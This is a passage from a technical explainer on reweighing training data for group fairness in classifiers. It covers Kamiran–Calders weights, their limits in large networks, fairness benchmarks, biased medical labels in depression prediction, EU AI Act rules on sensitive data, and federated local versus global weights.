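This is equivalent to keeping the original model and using a different cut-off for each group. With a threshold of 50%, the reweighed model accepts women whose original estimate was above 31% and men whose estimate was above 73%. The legal objection to applying group-specific cut-offs after training therefore also applies to reweighing with the group as a feature.

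A model that does not have the group as an input cannot add a separate amount for each group. It can only change how it uses the other features, so the effect of reweighing depends on how closely those features are related to the group.

### Why the predictions can still have a gap

Reweighing may change little, as a small example shows. A dataset has equal numbers of men and women and one feature x, such as a professional certificate, which 80% of the men and 40% of the women have. For both sexes, the probability of a positive label is 0.8 with the certificate and 0.2 without it. The base rates are therefore 68% for men, 44% for women and 56% overall.

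The weights are 0.82 for men with a positive label, 1.38 for men with a negative one, 1.27 for women with a positive label and 0.79 for women with a negative one. In the weighted data, both sexes have a base rate of 56%. The table shows what a model that fits these data perfectly would estimate.

| | Unweighted | Weighted, sees only x | Weighted, sees x and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with certificate | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
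| Men without | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Women with certificate | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Women without | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gap in average estimate | 24 points | 21 points | 7 points |
| Gap in selections at a threshold of 0.5 | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, all three models select exactly the people with a certificate, who make up 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The weights changed the estimates but moved none of them across the threshold. When features take many values, more people are close to the threshold and some decisions change. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, where the logistic regression included group as a feature, reweighing roughly halved the gap between groups in positive predictions.

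The remaining gap in the average estimate arises because reweighing also changes how common the certificate is within each group. In the weighted data, 75% of the men and 47% of the women have one. At these rates, the estimates in the last column average 56% for both sexes. Real applicants still have certificates at the original rates of 80% and 40%, so their average estimates differ by 7 points.

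Reweighing removes the gap completely if the certificate predicts the label only because it is a proxy for sex. Suppose 68% of men and 44% of women have a positive label, whether or not they have a certificate. Without weights, a model that uses only x estimates 0.60 for people with a certificate and 0.50 for those without. After reweighing, it estimates 0.56 for everyone.

Reweighing therefore stops a model from using a feature as a stand-in for the group, but not from using a feature that predicts the label within each group, even if one group has that feature much more often. In the table of ten applicants, the tree's decisions did not change because job type seems to predict the label within each group, though ten records are too few to be sure.

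### Large networks that fit the training data perfectly

The model so far could not predict every label correctly, so the weights determined which errors it made. A large neural network may be able to fit every training label. The weights then have little effect, because multiplying a loss that is already close to zero by 50 makes little difference.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. Networks trained with different weights then classified pictures the same way about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values.

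Their explanation builds on earlier theory about linear models. If a model can separate the classes perfectly, long training with the logarithmic loss moves its decision boundary towards the one with the widest margin between them. That boundary depends on where the closest examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the model, and showed that losses which fall more slowly towards zero restore the effect of the weights.

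*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) is the early study closest to reweighing for fairness. It applied balanced weights to the four cells of hair colour and gender in a dataset of celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. The smallest network still made errors on the training data, and its error rate on new photographs was 25.6% in the cell where it did worst. Large networks made no training errors, but their error rate on new photographs in the worst cell was over 60%. They had memorised the few blond men and relied on gender for everyone else. Discarding examples from the large cells worked much better than weighting, even when it left less than 5% of the data.

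Recent work confirms the basic finding and clarifies when weights still help. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the experiment with cats and dogs on a smaller scale, and the effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied the training before that point, using a network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In the paper's mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

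How much this matters depends on how long people train the model. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that the move towards the widest margin is extremely slow even in linear models. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, a language model that users typically adapt to a new task in three or four epochs. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, so ordinary training would stop while the weights still affected the model.

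Weights also keep their effect if only a small part of a large network is retrained. Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on new data that it could not fit perfectly, and found that the weights worked but their ratio had to be larger than the ratio of the class sizes. With a minority class of 20% and one parameter for every five examples, the usual ratio of weights is 4 to 1, while their formula gives 7 to 1. If the number of parameters per example reaches twice the minority's share, no finite weight equalises the two error rates. The formula is for class weights and the squared loss, so it does not directly give a correction for Kamiran–Calders weights.

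The case for discarding data instead of weighting it is also less clear than it seemed in 2020. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for data from several sources, reviews the later literature and reports that both approaches are competitive on common benchmarks with unequal classes or groups.

Most of these experiments used images and class weights, but reweighing is mostly used on tabular data. In a table with few columns, people with identical features often have different labels, so no model can fit every label. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Kamiran–Calders weights affected a small neural network trained on 7,000 simulated records about as strongly as they affected logistic regression. A large network or a fully grown decision tree could still memorise the labels in a table with many columns.

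The training error in each cell shows whether this has happened. If it is close to zero everywhere, one should train the same model without weights and compare the two models' predictions on new data. If the predictions hardly differ, a smaller model or earlier stopping may restore the weights' effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, may also restore it, although it did not in Vo's experiments when one class was much rarer than the other. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not restore it in Vo's experiments or in Byrd and Lipton's. Byrd and Lipton also object that with such remedies the size of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty or the stopping time, and the formula for the weights gives no guidance on how to choose either.

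## Tests on pooled data

### The 2012 experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested reweighing, massaging and the two forms of sampling on three datasets, each with all its records in one table.

| Dataset | Records used | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| Dutch 2001 census | 60,420 records | High-level occupation | Women and men |
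| Communities and Crimes | 1,994 US communities | High or low violent crime | Communities with a larger or smaller Black population |

The tests used naive Bayes, a decision tree and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three or seven neighbours, all with default settings. Each combination of method and model went through ten-fold cross-validation with unaltered test records. The predictions from all ten folds were pooled to calculate one accuracy and one gap in positive predictions per combination, so the results do not show how much these figures vary from one split to another.

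The text gives exact results mainly for preferential sampling on Census Income. With a decision tree, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. With a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier that had no access to sex at prediction time, the gap fell from 17.93 to 0.11 points.

The results for reweighing appear only in graphs, so they can be read only approximately. On Census Income, the accuracies of all the methods, including reweighing, lie between about 79% and 87%. Kamiran and Calders conclude that reweighing reduced the gap and kept accuracy high, but did less well than massaging and preferential sampling. This is probably because those two methods concentrate on borderline cases, whose predictions can easily change, while reweighing gives everyone in a cell the same weight.

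A model that predicts "low income" for everyone is right about 76% of the time on Census Income and has no gap. The decision tree was about 10 points more accurate, so the 1.75 points it lost with preferential sampling were about a sixth of its advantage.

On the other two datasets, the pre-processing methods greatly reduced initial gaps of around 40 points with little loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two in-processing methods on Census Income. Among results with gaps of 0 to 4 points, pre-processing matched decision trees that account for discrimination during training, and clearly beat a method that combines three naive Bayes models. The graph uses one symbol for all the pre-processing methods, so it does not show how well reweighing in particular performed.

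### How much accuracy equal selection rates cost

The 2012 paper also calculates the least accuracy that a classifier must lose to narrow the gap. The calculation starts with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every recorded label and so has the same gap as the data. Let d be the number of people, d_b the number in the disadvantaged group and d_w the number in the favoured group. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is

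min(d_b, d_w) / d × reduction in the gap.

If the overall positive rate has to stay the same, it is

2 × (d_b / d) × (d_w / d) × reduction in the gap.

Both formulas are linear, so every point of reduction costs the same amount of accuracy.

The proof shows that the best classifier accepts extra members of the disadvantaged group or rejects extra members of the favoured group, and makes no other errors. Each error lowers accuracy by 1/d and narrows the gap by 1/d_b or 1/d_w, depending on the person's group, so errors in the smaller group narrow it most. If the positive rate is fixed, every extra acceptance needs a matching rejection. Each pair lowers accuracy by 2/d and narrows the gap by 1/d_b + 1/d_w, which gives the second formula.

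Census Income has 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points. Closing the gap completely has the following minimum cost:

| | Positive rate may change | Positive rate fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost per point of gap | 0.33 points | 0.44 points |
| Changed predictions | 3,149 women to positive | 2,105 women to positive, 2,105 men to negative |
| Positive predictions in each group | 30.4% | 23.9% |
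| Total loss of accuracy | 6.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Remaining accuracy | 93.6% | 91.4% |

No classifier without a gap can exceed these accuracies on this dataset. The models in the experiments were well below them, at 87% or less. The theorem doesn't prove that an ordinary model has to become less accurate when its gap closes, because a better model could be more accurate and also have a smaller gap.

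The loss of accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. In the earlier example of a company with 900 male and 100 female applicants, closing a gap of 20 points lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by only 2 points, or by 3.6 if the positive rate is fixed. With two groups of equal size, it would lower accuracy by 10 points in either case. A small loss of overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a method if one group is small.

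A second theorem covers imperfect classifiers, assuming that predictions are changed at random among people with the same group and predicted label. Some changes correct mistakes, so the expected loss of accuracy is that of a perfect classifier multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1. This factor is 0.72 for the decision tree with 86.05% accuracy. Reducing the tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points in this way would lower its accuracy by about 3.1 points, or 4.2 with a fixed positive rate.

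Preferential sampling lowered accuracy by only 1.75 points. Changing predictions at random loses accuracy unnecessarily because it affects clear cases as often as doubtful ones. If a model produces scores, one can change the least certain predictions first by using a separate cut-off for each group. The first reductions in the gap then reduce accuracy only a little, and later ones reduce it more. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on Census Income, this worked considerably better than random changes for all three types of model they tried.

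### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Four recent benchmarks include reweighing. *Where to Intervene?* compares eight methods from AIF360 that act before, during or after training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares Kamiran–Calders weights with equal weights and with weights found by a search algorithm. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compares reweighing with three other pre-processing methods. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how eight methods change the results for each group.

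| Benchmark | Data | Models | Runs | Measures of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where to Intervene?* | Adult, COMPAS, newer census data from Utah, simulated data | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | 20 random seeds | Gaps in positive predictions, true positive rates and accuracy |
| Saini and colleagues | Nine public datasets and two on depression after childbirth | Random forest | 20 splits, 1,000 models per method on each | Gaps in positive predictions and false negative rates |
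| Oldfield and colleagues | Five datasets; published model results for Adult | Logistic regression | One split | Five, including statistical parity and average odds |
| Chen and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, bank marketing, healthcare needs | Four common types | 20 splits | Rates for each group and the gaps between them |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

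In *Where to Intervene?*, reweighing was the most reliable of the three pre-processing methods. It mainly reduced the statistical parity difference, had a limited effect on the equal opportunity difference, and lowered accuracy somewhat. The better of the two in-processing methods lost less accuracy but reduced these differences less.

Two post-processing methods did best overall. One changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, while the other changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates. The benchmark combined predictive performance and the gap into one score, on which 0 is ideal. The better of these two methods beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of 11,088 paired comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.02.

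Both post-processing methods in this ranking need to know a person's group when making a decision, but reweighing does not. The ranking comes from models trained on synthetic records, generated with noise to protect privacy, and tested on real ones. The benchmark also ran the methods on the original data, but shows those results only in graphs. The benchmark paper describes pre-processing as more fragile when the training data contain this privacy noise, so reweighing may compare better on ordinary data.

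Saini and colleagues found no clear benefit from Kamiran–Calders weights. For each method and split, they took the best combinations of predictive performance and fairness among 1,000 random forests and calculated the share of the space of possible results that these combinations covered. A larger share is better. When they measured fairness by positive predictions, Kamiran–Calders weights increased the share by an estimated 0.05 compared with equal weights (95% interval −0.04 to 0.14). When they used false negative rates, the estimated difference was close to zero.

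The search algorithm tried different weights for the cells and kept those that gave good combinations of the two goals. When the goals were accuracy and positive predictions, it beat Kamiran–Calders weights on ten of the eleven datasets. But the comparison favours the search, because its 1,000 models use many different weights and so cover many compromises between accuracy and fairness, while the models for each of the other methods differ only in their random seeds. Someone who needs a single model can use only one of these compromises. Still, the result suggests that the standard formula doesn't always give the best weights for a particular model.

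In a benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, reweighing removed the gaps in base rates from the data but did not fully remove bias from predictions. The gaps fell to zero on Adult (from 19.5 points), COMPAS (13.5) and German Credit (7.5), as the reweighing formula guarantees. They then trained a logistic regression on Adult and varied its decision threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing brought the statistical parity difference closer to zero, and balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, stayed about the same. The average odds difference still fluctuated with the threshold. A gap of zero is also not enough on its own. Another method in the benchmark, which learns a new representation of the data, closed the gap on German Credit by giving all 1,000 applicants a positive label.

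Chen and colleagues examined which group gains and which loses when a gap narrows. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions rose strongly in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the favoured group's fell strongly in 31.3% to 62.5%. These ranges cover all eight methods, so they do not isolate the effect of reweighing. Kamiran–Calders weights would still be likely to reduce the favoured group's rate, because they lower its base rate to raise the other group's.

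In an earlier and broader comparison, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks, using 11 measures of performance and four of fairness. Even the best method beat the others in only 30% of the scenarios, which is a reason not to rely on a single ranking.

### Why the effect depends on the model

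In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) applied reweighing to the Adult and COMPAS datasets, by race and by sex, and trained five types of model. Reweighing worked best with decision trees, eliminating their average odds and equal opportunity differences. Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes changed little. Logistic regression also changed little in most tests, but changed more when COMPAS was reweighed by sex.

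The decision trees still had a statistical parity difference, as models with equal error rates usually do when the groups' base rates differ in the test data.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers can use the weights only if the software applies them to the neighbours' votes. The standard version in scikit-learn does not accept these weights. With weighted votes, the number of neighbours matters. On Adult, the weights are about 2.19 for women with high incomes, 0.85 for women with low incomes, 0.79 for men with high incomes and 1.09 for men with low incomes. If a person's seven nearest neighbours are two women with high incomes and five with low incomes, the totals are 4.38 and 4.27, and the prediction changes from low to high income. If the neighbours are four men with high incomes and three with low incomes, the totals are 3.15 and 3.28, and the prediction changes from high to low.

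In naive Bayes, reweighing removes the factor for sex, but features that predict the label within each sex keep their influence. A decision tree chooses one feature at a time, so a small change in the weights can make it choose a different feature at the top, which changes every split below. This is consistent with Kamiran and Calders's finding that pre-processing is more effective with "unstable" models such as trees, which react strongly to changes in the training data.

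Their controlled test of this idea used massaging, which changes labels, so it doesn't carry over directly to reweighing. As they increased the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose. With one neighbour, the classifier responds strongly to changed labels but ignores weights.

Random forests average many trees, which makes them more stable than a single tree. Their trees are also often deep enough to fit most training labels, leaving few errors for the weights to influence. This may help explain why Saini and colleagues found so little effect.

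### How much results vary between data splits

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether reweighing has worked. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so a test set with a fifth of them has 200 people. If 60 are women and 140 are men, and a model selects about 70% of each group, the measured gap between the groups has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is larger than the 7.5-point gap between women and men in the dataset's labels. With 3,000 women and 7,000 men, the margin would be about 2 points.

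Repeated splits confirm that some datasets are much less reliable than others. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the average error rates of logistic regressions on COMPAS were similar across 100 splits. On German Credit, the estimates still varied widely after 1,000 splits and more than a million random forests.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) cites evidence that the random seed, model settings and data split can noticeably change fairness results. It also warns that averaging over several datasets can hide differences between them, and that testing with only one set of model settings may favour some methods by chance.

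A fair test of reweighing trains the weighted and unweighted models on the same splits and reports the difference for each split as well as the average. Using the same test records for both models removes much of the random variation from the comparison. But repeated splits reuse the same people, so even consistent results over 20 splits do not show that the effect would be the same for new applicants.

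## Deciding whether reweighing fits the problem

Reweighing can be a mistake even when it produces a large and consistent reduction in the gap between groups, because it equalises the groups' base rates in the training data whatever caused them to differ. Before using it, one should ask whether the difference in base rates comes from biased labels or exists in reality.

### Biased labels or a real difference

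Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients have an illness so it can offer them help. A minority group makes up 20% of the patients. In the majority group, 10% have the illness, and the hospital has recorded every case. The table shows four invented situations for the minority.

| Minority's recorded rate | Minority's true rate | Both groups' rate after reweighing | Effect on the minority |
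|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 9.4% | Overstates its risk |
| 7% | 10% | 9.4% | Corrects most of the under-recording |
| 13.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% | Understates its risk |
| 13.5% | 18% | 10.7% | Makes an existing understatement worse |

No calculation on the training data can show whether a recorded rate of 7% is accurate or too low, because the data would be the same in either case. Finding out requires either knowledge of how people got their labels or a second measurement that is less open to the same bias.

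Postpartum depression shows how hard it can be to decide whether reweighing fits. Models usually learn from diagnoses in medical records. To get a diagnosis, a woman has to see a clinician and describe her symptoms, and the clinician has to recognise and record them. Each of these steps can differ between groups.

There is good evidence that US clinicians miss more cases among Black women. *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders* (Hall, Montoya and colleagues, 2026) linked survey answers to insurance claims for Michigan women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Among women who reported symptoms, 44.5% of White women but 27.2% of Black women had a diagnosis. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (Ryckman, Peters and colleagues, 2026) covers 79,992 deliveries in Indiana. Black women had 23% higher odds of screening than White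 women but 40% lower odds of a diagnosis. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison did not account for symptoms. Hall and colleagues also mention a survey in seven US jurisdictions that found no racial difference in self-reported diagnoses.

The true rates are less clear. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) cites a study of 655 women in which Black women had about twice the odds of early depressive symptoms. By contrast, *Trends in prevalence and treatment of antepartum and postpartum depression* (2025) puts the rate after childbirth at 16.7% for White women and 10.4% for Black women. Those estimates have wide margins of error. They also count anyone with an antidepressant prescription, so better access to treatment raises a group's rate.

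Using a different label can reverse the gap. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, screens all patients for depression after they give birth. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict this screening result instead of a diagnosis. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had 38% to 47% higher odds of a positive result than non-Hispanic White patients, depending on the questionnaire.

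Reweighing therefore gave more weight to White patients who screened positive. Without it, the models predicted depression 23.8 percentage points more often for minority patients than for White patients, and the share of cases they missed was 18.4 points lower for minority patients. Reweighing shrank the gap in positive predictions to 2.2 points, but the models then missed a slightly larger share of minority cases than of White cases. Wong and colleagues warn that this may perpetuate bias against minority patients. They also cite evidence that low-income Black women report milder symptoms than others with the same diagnosis. If so, the true gap is wider than the recorded one, and reweighing moves the model's predictions further from the truth.

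### Using an outside estimate of the true rate

Even when under-recording explains the whole gap, the standard weights may equalise the groups at the wrong rate. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) evaluated a depression model for a US academic hospital. The hospital's 2019 records showed postpartum depression in about 14% of White patients and 7% of non-White patients. Published estimates put the true rate at about one in seven (14%), so Liu and colleagues suspected that the records showed who received treatment rather than who was ill.

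If one in seven is right for both groups, the White patients' recorded rate is already accurate. Kamiran–Calders weights would nevertheless lower it to the overall recorded rate of 9.8%. To avoid this, one can replace the overall rate with an outside estimate:

weight for label y in group s = estimated true share of y in s / recorded share of y in s.

For patients with recorded depression, Kamiran–Calders weights at the 2019 rates would be about 0.7 if they are White and 1.5 if they are non-White. Weights based on a true rate of one in seven would be about 1.0 and 2.2. The formula also allows a different estimate of the true rate for each group, so it can correct the part of a gap that comes from biased labels and keep the rest.

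In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 2019 data, both kinds of weights reduced the share of recorded cases detected, from 95% with the original model to 66% with Kamiran–Calders weights and 71% with weights based on the published rate. The difference between the groups' detection rates remained small, so detection must have fallen in both groups. Reweighing alone is unlikely to explain a fall in both, because it should raise predictions for the group with the lower base rate. The new weights may have replaced an earlier correction for the rarity of depression.

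The hospital's team preferred a model retrained without race, which detected 94% of recorded cases and reduced the gap in positive predictions from 17.5 to 9.4 points. They acknowledge that if clinicians underdiagnose non-White patients, this model could perpetuate the disparity.

Reweighing cannot recover missed diagnoses. Women whose depression clinicians missed are still labelled healthy in the training data, and reweighing only gives more influence to the recorded cases in their group. This helps if the missed cases resemble the recorded ones. If clinicians mostly recognise severe depression in one group, the model will learn to find mainly severe cases in that group.

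### When the difference is real

*Reweighting is not Harmless* examines reweighing when the labels are correct. It uses simulated data in which the outcome depends on a person's group and on three features unrelated to it. Group B always has a base rate of 10%. Group A has a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5% and makes up either 20% or 50% of the data, which gives six conditions.

The simulation ran 3,000 times. Each run generated 10,000 records per condition, used 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and trained six types of classifier with and without Kamiran–Calders weights. The figures below are for logistic regression unless another model is named.

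Reweighing changed almost nothing when the groups had equal base rates. When the base rates differed, it roughly halved the gap in positive predictions and narrowed the gap in the false negative rate, the share of actual cases that the model misses. The table shows the condition in which the minority has the higher base rate.

| | Minority before | Minority after | Majority before | Majority after |
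|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 12.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| False negative rate | 30.7% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 38.9% |

The gap in false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group, an extra 82 for every 10,000 members.

This change is barely visible in overall accuracy, which moved by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition. In a population of 10,000 with these groups, the model misses about 16 more cases among the 2,000 minority members and 17 fewer among the 8,000 majority members. False alarms change by similar numbers in the opposite direction.

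The cost depends strongly on the size of the group with the higher base rate:

| Share of the data | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 or 5.3 points | 48 or 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

A small group shifts most because the overall base rate is close to the larger group's, as in the earlier company example. When the minority's rate is 13.5% and the majority's is 10%, the minority's rate has to move 2.8 points to reach the overall rate, and the majority's only 0.7. For the same reason, a minority with a lower base rate gains most. Its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0.

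The number of cases near the decision threshold also matters. For groups of equal size, the rise was 3.6 points when the group's base rate was 13.5% and 5.3 points when it was 10%, although the groups differed equally in log-odds. The group with the 10% base rate had more cases close to the threshold, so a similar shift pushed more of them below it.

The false negative rate for the minority with the higher base rate rose under all six classifiers, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree is the clearest example of what can go wrong, because its false negative rates for the two groups differed by only 0.3 points before reweighing and by 4.3 points afterwards, to the minority's disadvantage. The weights depend only on the group and label counts, so reweighing applies the same correction whether or not the model's error rates differ between the groups.

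*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) reports a similar result for real surgical patients. Reweighing by language changed the ratio of true positive rates for patients who did not speak English from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equality. Reweighing by neighbourhood deprivation made the model less fair by race.

The simulation's exact figures may not carry over to other data. Its features were unrelated to the group, so a model could detect group differences only through the group variable itself. Real data contain proxies for the group, and many models do not receive the group as an input. The simulation also used a single threshold of 0.5, although hospitals often prefer a lower one for screening.

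Its features also predicted the outcome unusually well. The AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, was 0.96 for the logistic regression but only 0.60 to 0.64 for Wong and colleagues' models. In their data, reweighing almost closed the gap in positive predictions instead of halving it, probably because race was an input and had more influence when the other features were weaker.

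*Reweighting is not Harmless* accepts that the same shift can correct a bias if a group's labels undercount its cases. It recommends reweighing when the groups should have equal rates of positive predictions and there is evidence that current decisions select too many people from one group and too few from the other. Biased hiring can meet these conditions, but missed diagnoses often do not, because the other group has not been overdiagnosed.

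### Alternatives that address the label or the errors

If the label is the problem, a better label is usually the best solution. The review *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by their predicted future costs, which disadvantaged Black patients. Predicting illness instead considerably increased the share of Black patients who qualified. But a better measurement may be expensive or unavailable, and it can have its own biases, as the depression questionnaires show.

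If the labels are sound and the problem is unequal error rates, one can use a separate threshold for each group. For example, to detect 80% of cases in every group, one sets each group's threshold so that 80% of its members with a positive label in the validation data score above it. This targets the false negative rate directly and does not require equal base rates.

Group-specific thresholds have several drawbacks:

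- They require each person's group at the moment of decision, and two people with the same predicted risk can get different decisions.
- They equalise the detection of recorded cases only. Liu and colleagues point out that equal error rates presume a gold standard, while some patients who need care may be missing from the records.
- They are unreliable for small groups. With 40 positive cases and a false negative rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 12 points in either direction.
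- Equal false negative rates can come with unequal false positive rates.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* suggests such thresholds as an alternative but does not test them. In *Where to Intervene?*, the benchmark described earlier, methods that adjust predictions after training did slightly better overall than reweighing.

A simpler option is to lower the threshold for everyone, which finds more cases in every group without using group membership. In Liu and colleagues' 2019 data, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the share of patients with a positive prediction from 13% to 19%. This increase may be acceptable when a false alarm leads only to an offer of advice. Lowering the threshold does not work when the number of places is fixed, and it does not guarantee equal error rates.

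### Whether EU law allows the use of sensitive data

Reweighing requires knowing the group of every person in the training data. In the European Union, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so using them requires only an ordinary legal basis under data protection law.

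Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act used to contain an exception for correcting bias that applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as companies that develop recruitment software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary on an independent information site, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, but providers can already use the exception to prepare for them.

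The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The full text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
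- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

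The rule on deletion matters for the weights too, because each combination of group and label usually has its own weight, so anyone with the labels and weights can work out each person's group. Deleting the ethnicity column but keeping the weights would leave each person's ethnicity recoverable.

Article 4a seems to suit reweighing best when the attribute is used only to compute the weights and check the results. A model that takes ethnicity as an input, or applies a different threshold to each ethnic group, needs this information for every new decision. That is hard to reconcile with deleting the data once the bias is corrected, so such a model may need another legal basis. The exception also covers only the processing of data, and anti-discrimination law separately determines whether the resulting decisions are lawful.

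### Figures to report before and after

A report on reweighing should state where the labels come from, why the base rates differ, and whether the model receives the sensitive attribute. It should also give these figures for each group:

- The number of people and of positive labels, in the training and the test data.
- The recorded base rate, with any outside estimate of the true rate.
- The weight of each cell and the group's effective sample size.
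- The rate of positive predictions on unaltered test data, before and after reweighing.
- The false negative and false positive rates before and after, with margins of error.
- The change in missed cases and false alarms per 10,000 members.
- If the gap in false negative rates narrowed, the part that came from one group getting worse, which is the rise in that group's rate divided by the reduction in the gap.

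## Local and global weights on the same data

In federated learning, local weights come from each client's own counts and global weights from the totals over all clients. Local weights remove the difference in label rates between groups within each client, while global weights remove it in the clients' combined data.

### The two procedures

Abay and colleagues at IBM proposed both procedures in 2020. With local weights, each client computes Kamiran–Calders weights from its own counts before training and uses them in every round. The server receives no counts, and its procedure does not change. A client can use local weights even if the other clients do not.

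Global weights require an exchange before training starts:

1. The server asks every client for its cell counts.
2. Each client sends its counts, after adding random noise to protect privacy.
3. The server adds up the counts over all clients and computes one table of weights.
4. The server sends this table to every client.
5. Each client attaches the weights to its examples and trains with them.

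The global weights use the usual formula, with every count summed over all clients. Abay and colleagues print the formula with a single client's cell count in the denominator instead of the sum. This must be a misprint, since the next step of their algorithm sends the same weights to every client.

Code that copied the misprint would give each client different weights, and the weights at any client with examples in all four cells would add up to N, the total number of records across all clients. A client with 100 of 10,000 records would have an average weight of 100. One can detect the error by checking that all clients have the same table of weights and that the weights add up to N across all clients, not at each one.

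Global weights also depend on which clients take part. Abay and colleagues warn that they do not suit systems in which clients join or leave during training, because each arrival or departure alters the totals. Each client's local weights stay valid whatever the other clients do.

### An example with two clients

Two clients have 100 records each. Most of client A's records are about men, and most of client B's are about women.

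| | Client A | Client B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a positive label | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Women with a positive label | 10 of 20 (50%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Gap (men minus women) | 25 points | 12.5 points | 36 points |

For men with a positive label at client A, the local weight is 80 × 70 / (100 × 60) = 0.93. The global weight is 100 × 100 / (200 × 68) = 0.74. These are all the weights:

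| Cell | Local weight at A | Local weight at B | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Men, negative | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| Women, positive | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| Women, negative | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The next table shows the base rates in the weighted data.

| | No weights | Local weights | Global weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men at A | 75% | 70% | 58.5% |
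| Women at A | 50% | 70% | 68.0% |
| Men at B | 40% | 30% | 23.9% |
| Women at B | 27.5% | 30% | 44.6% |
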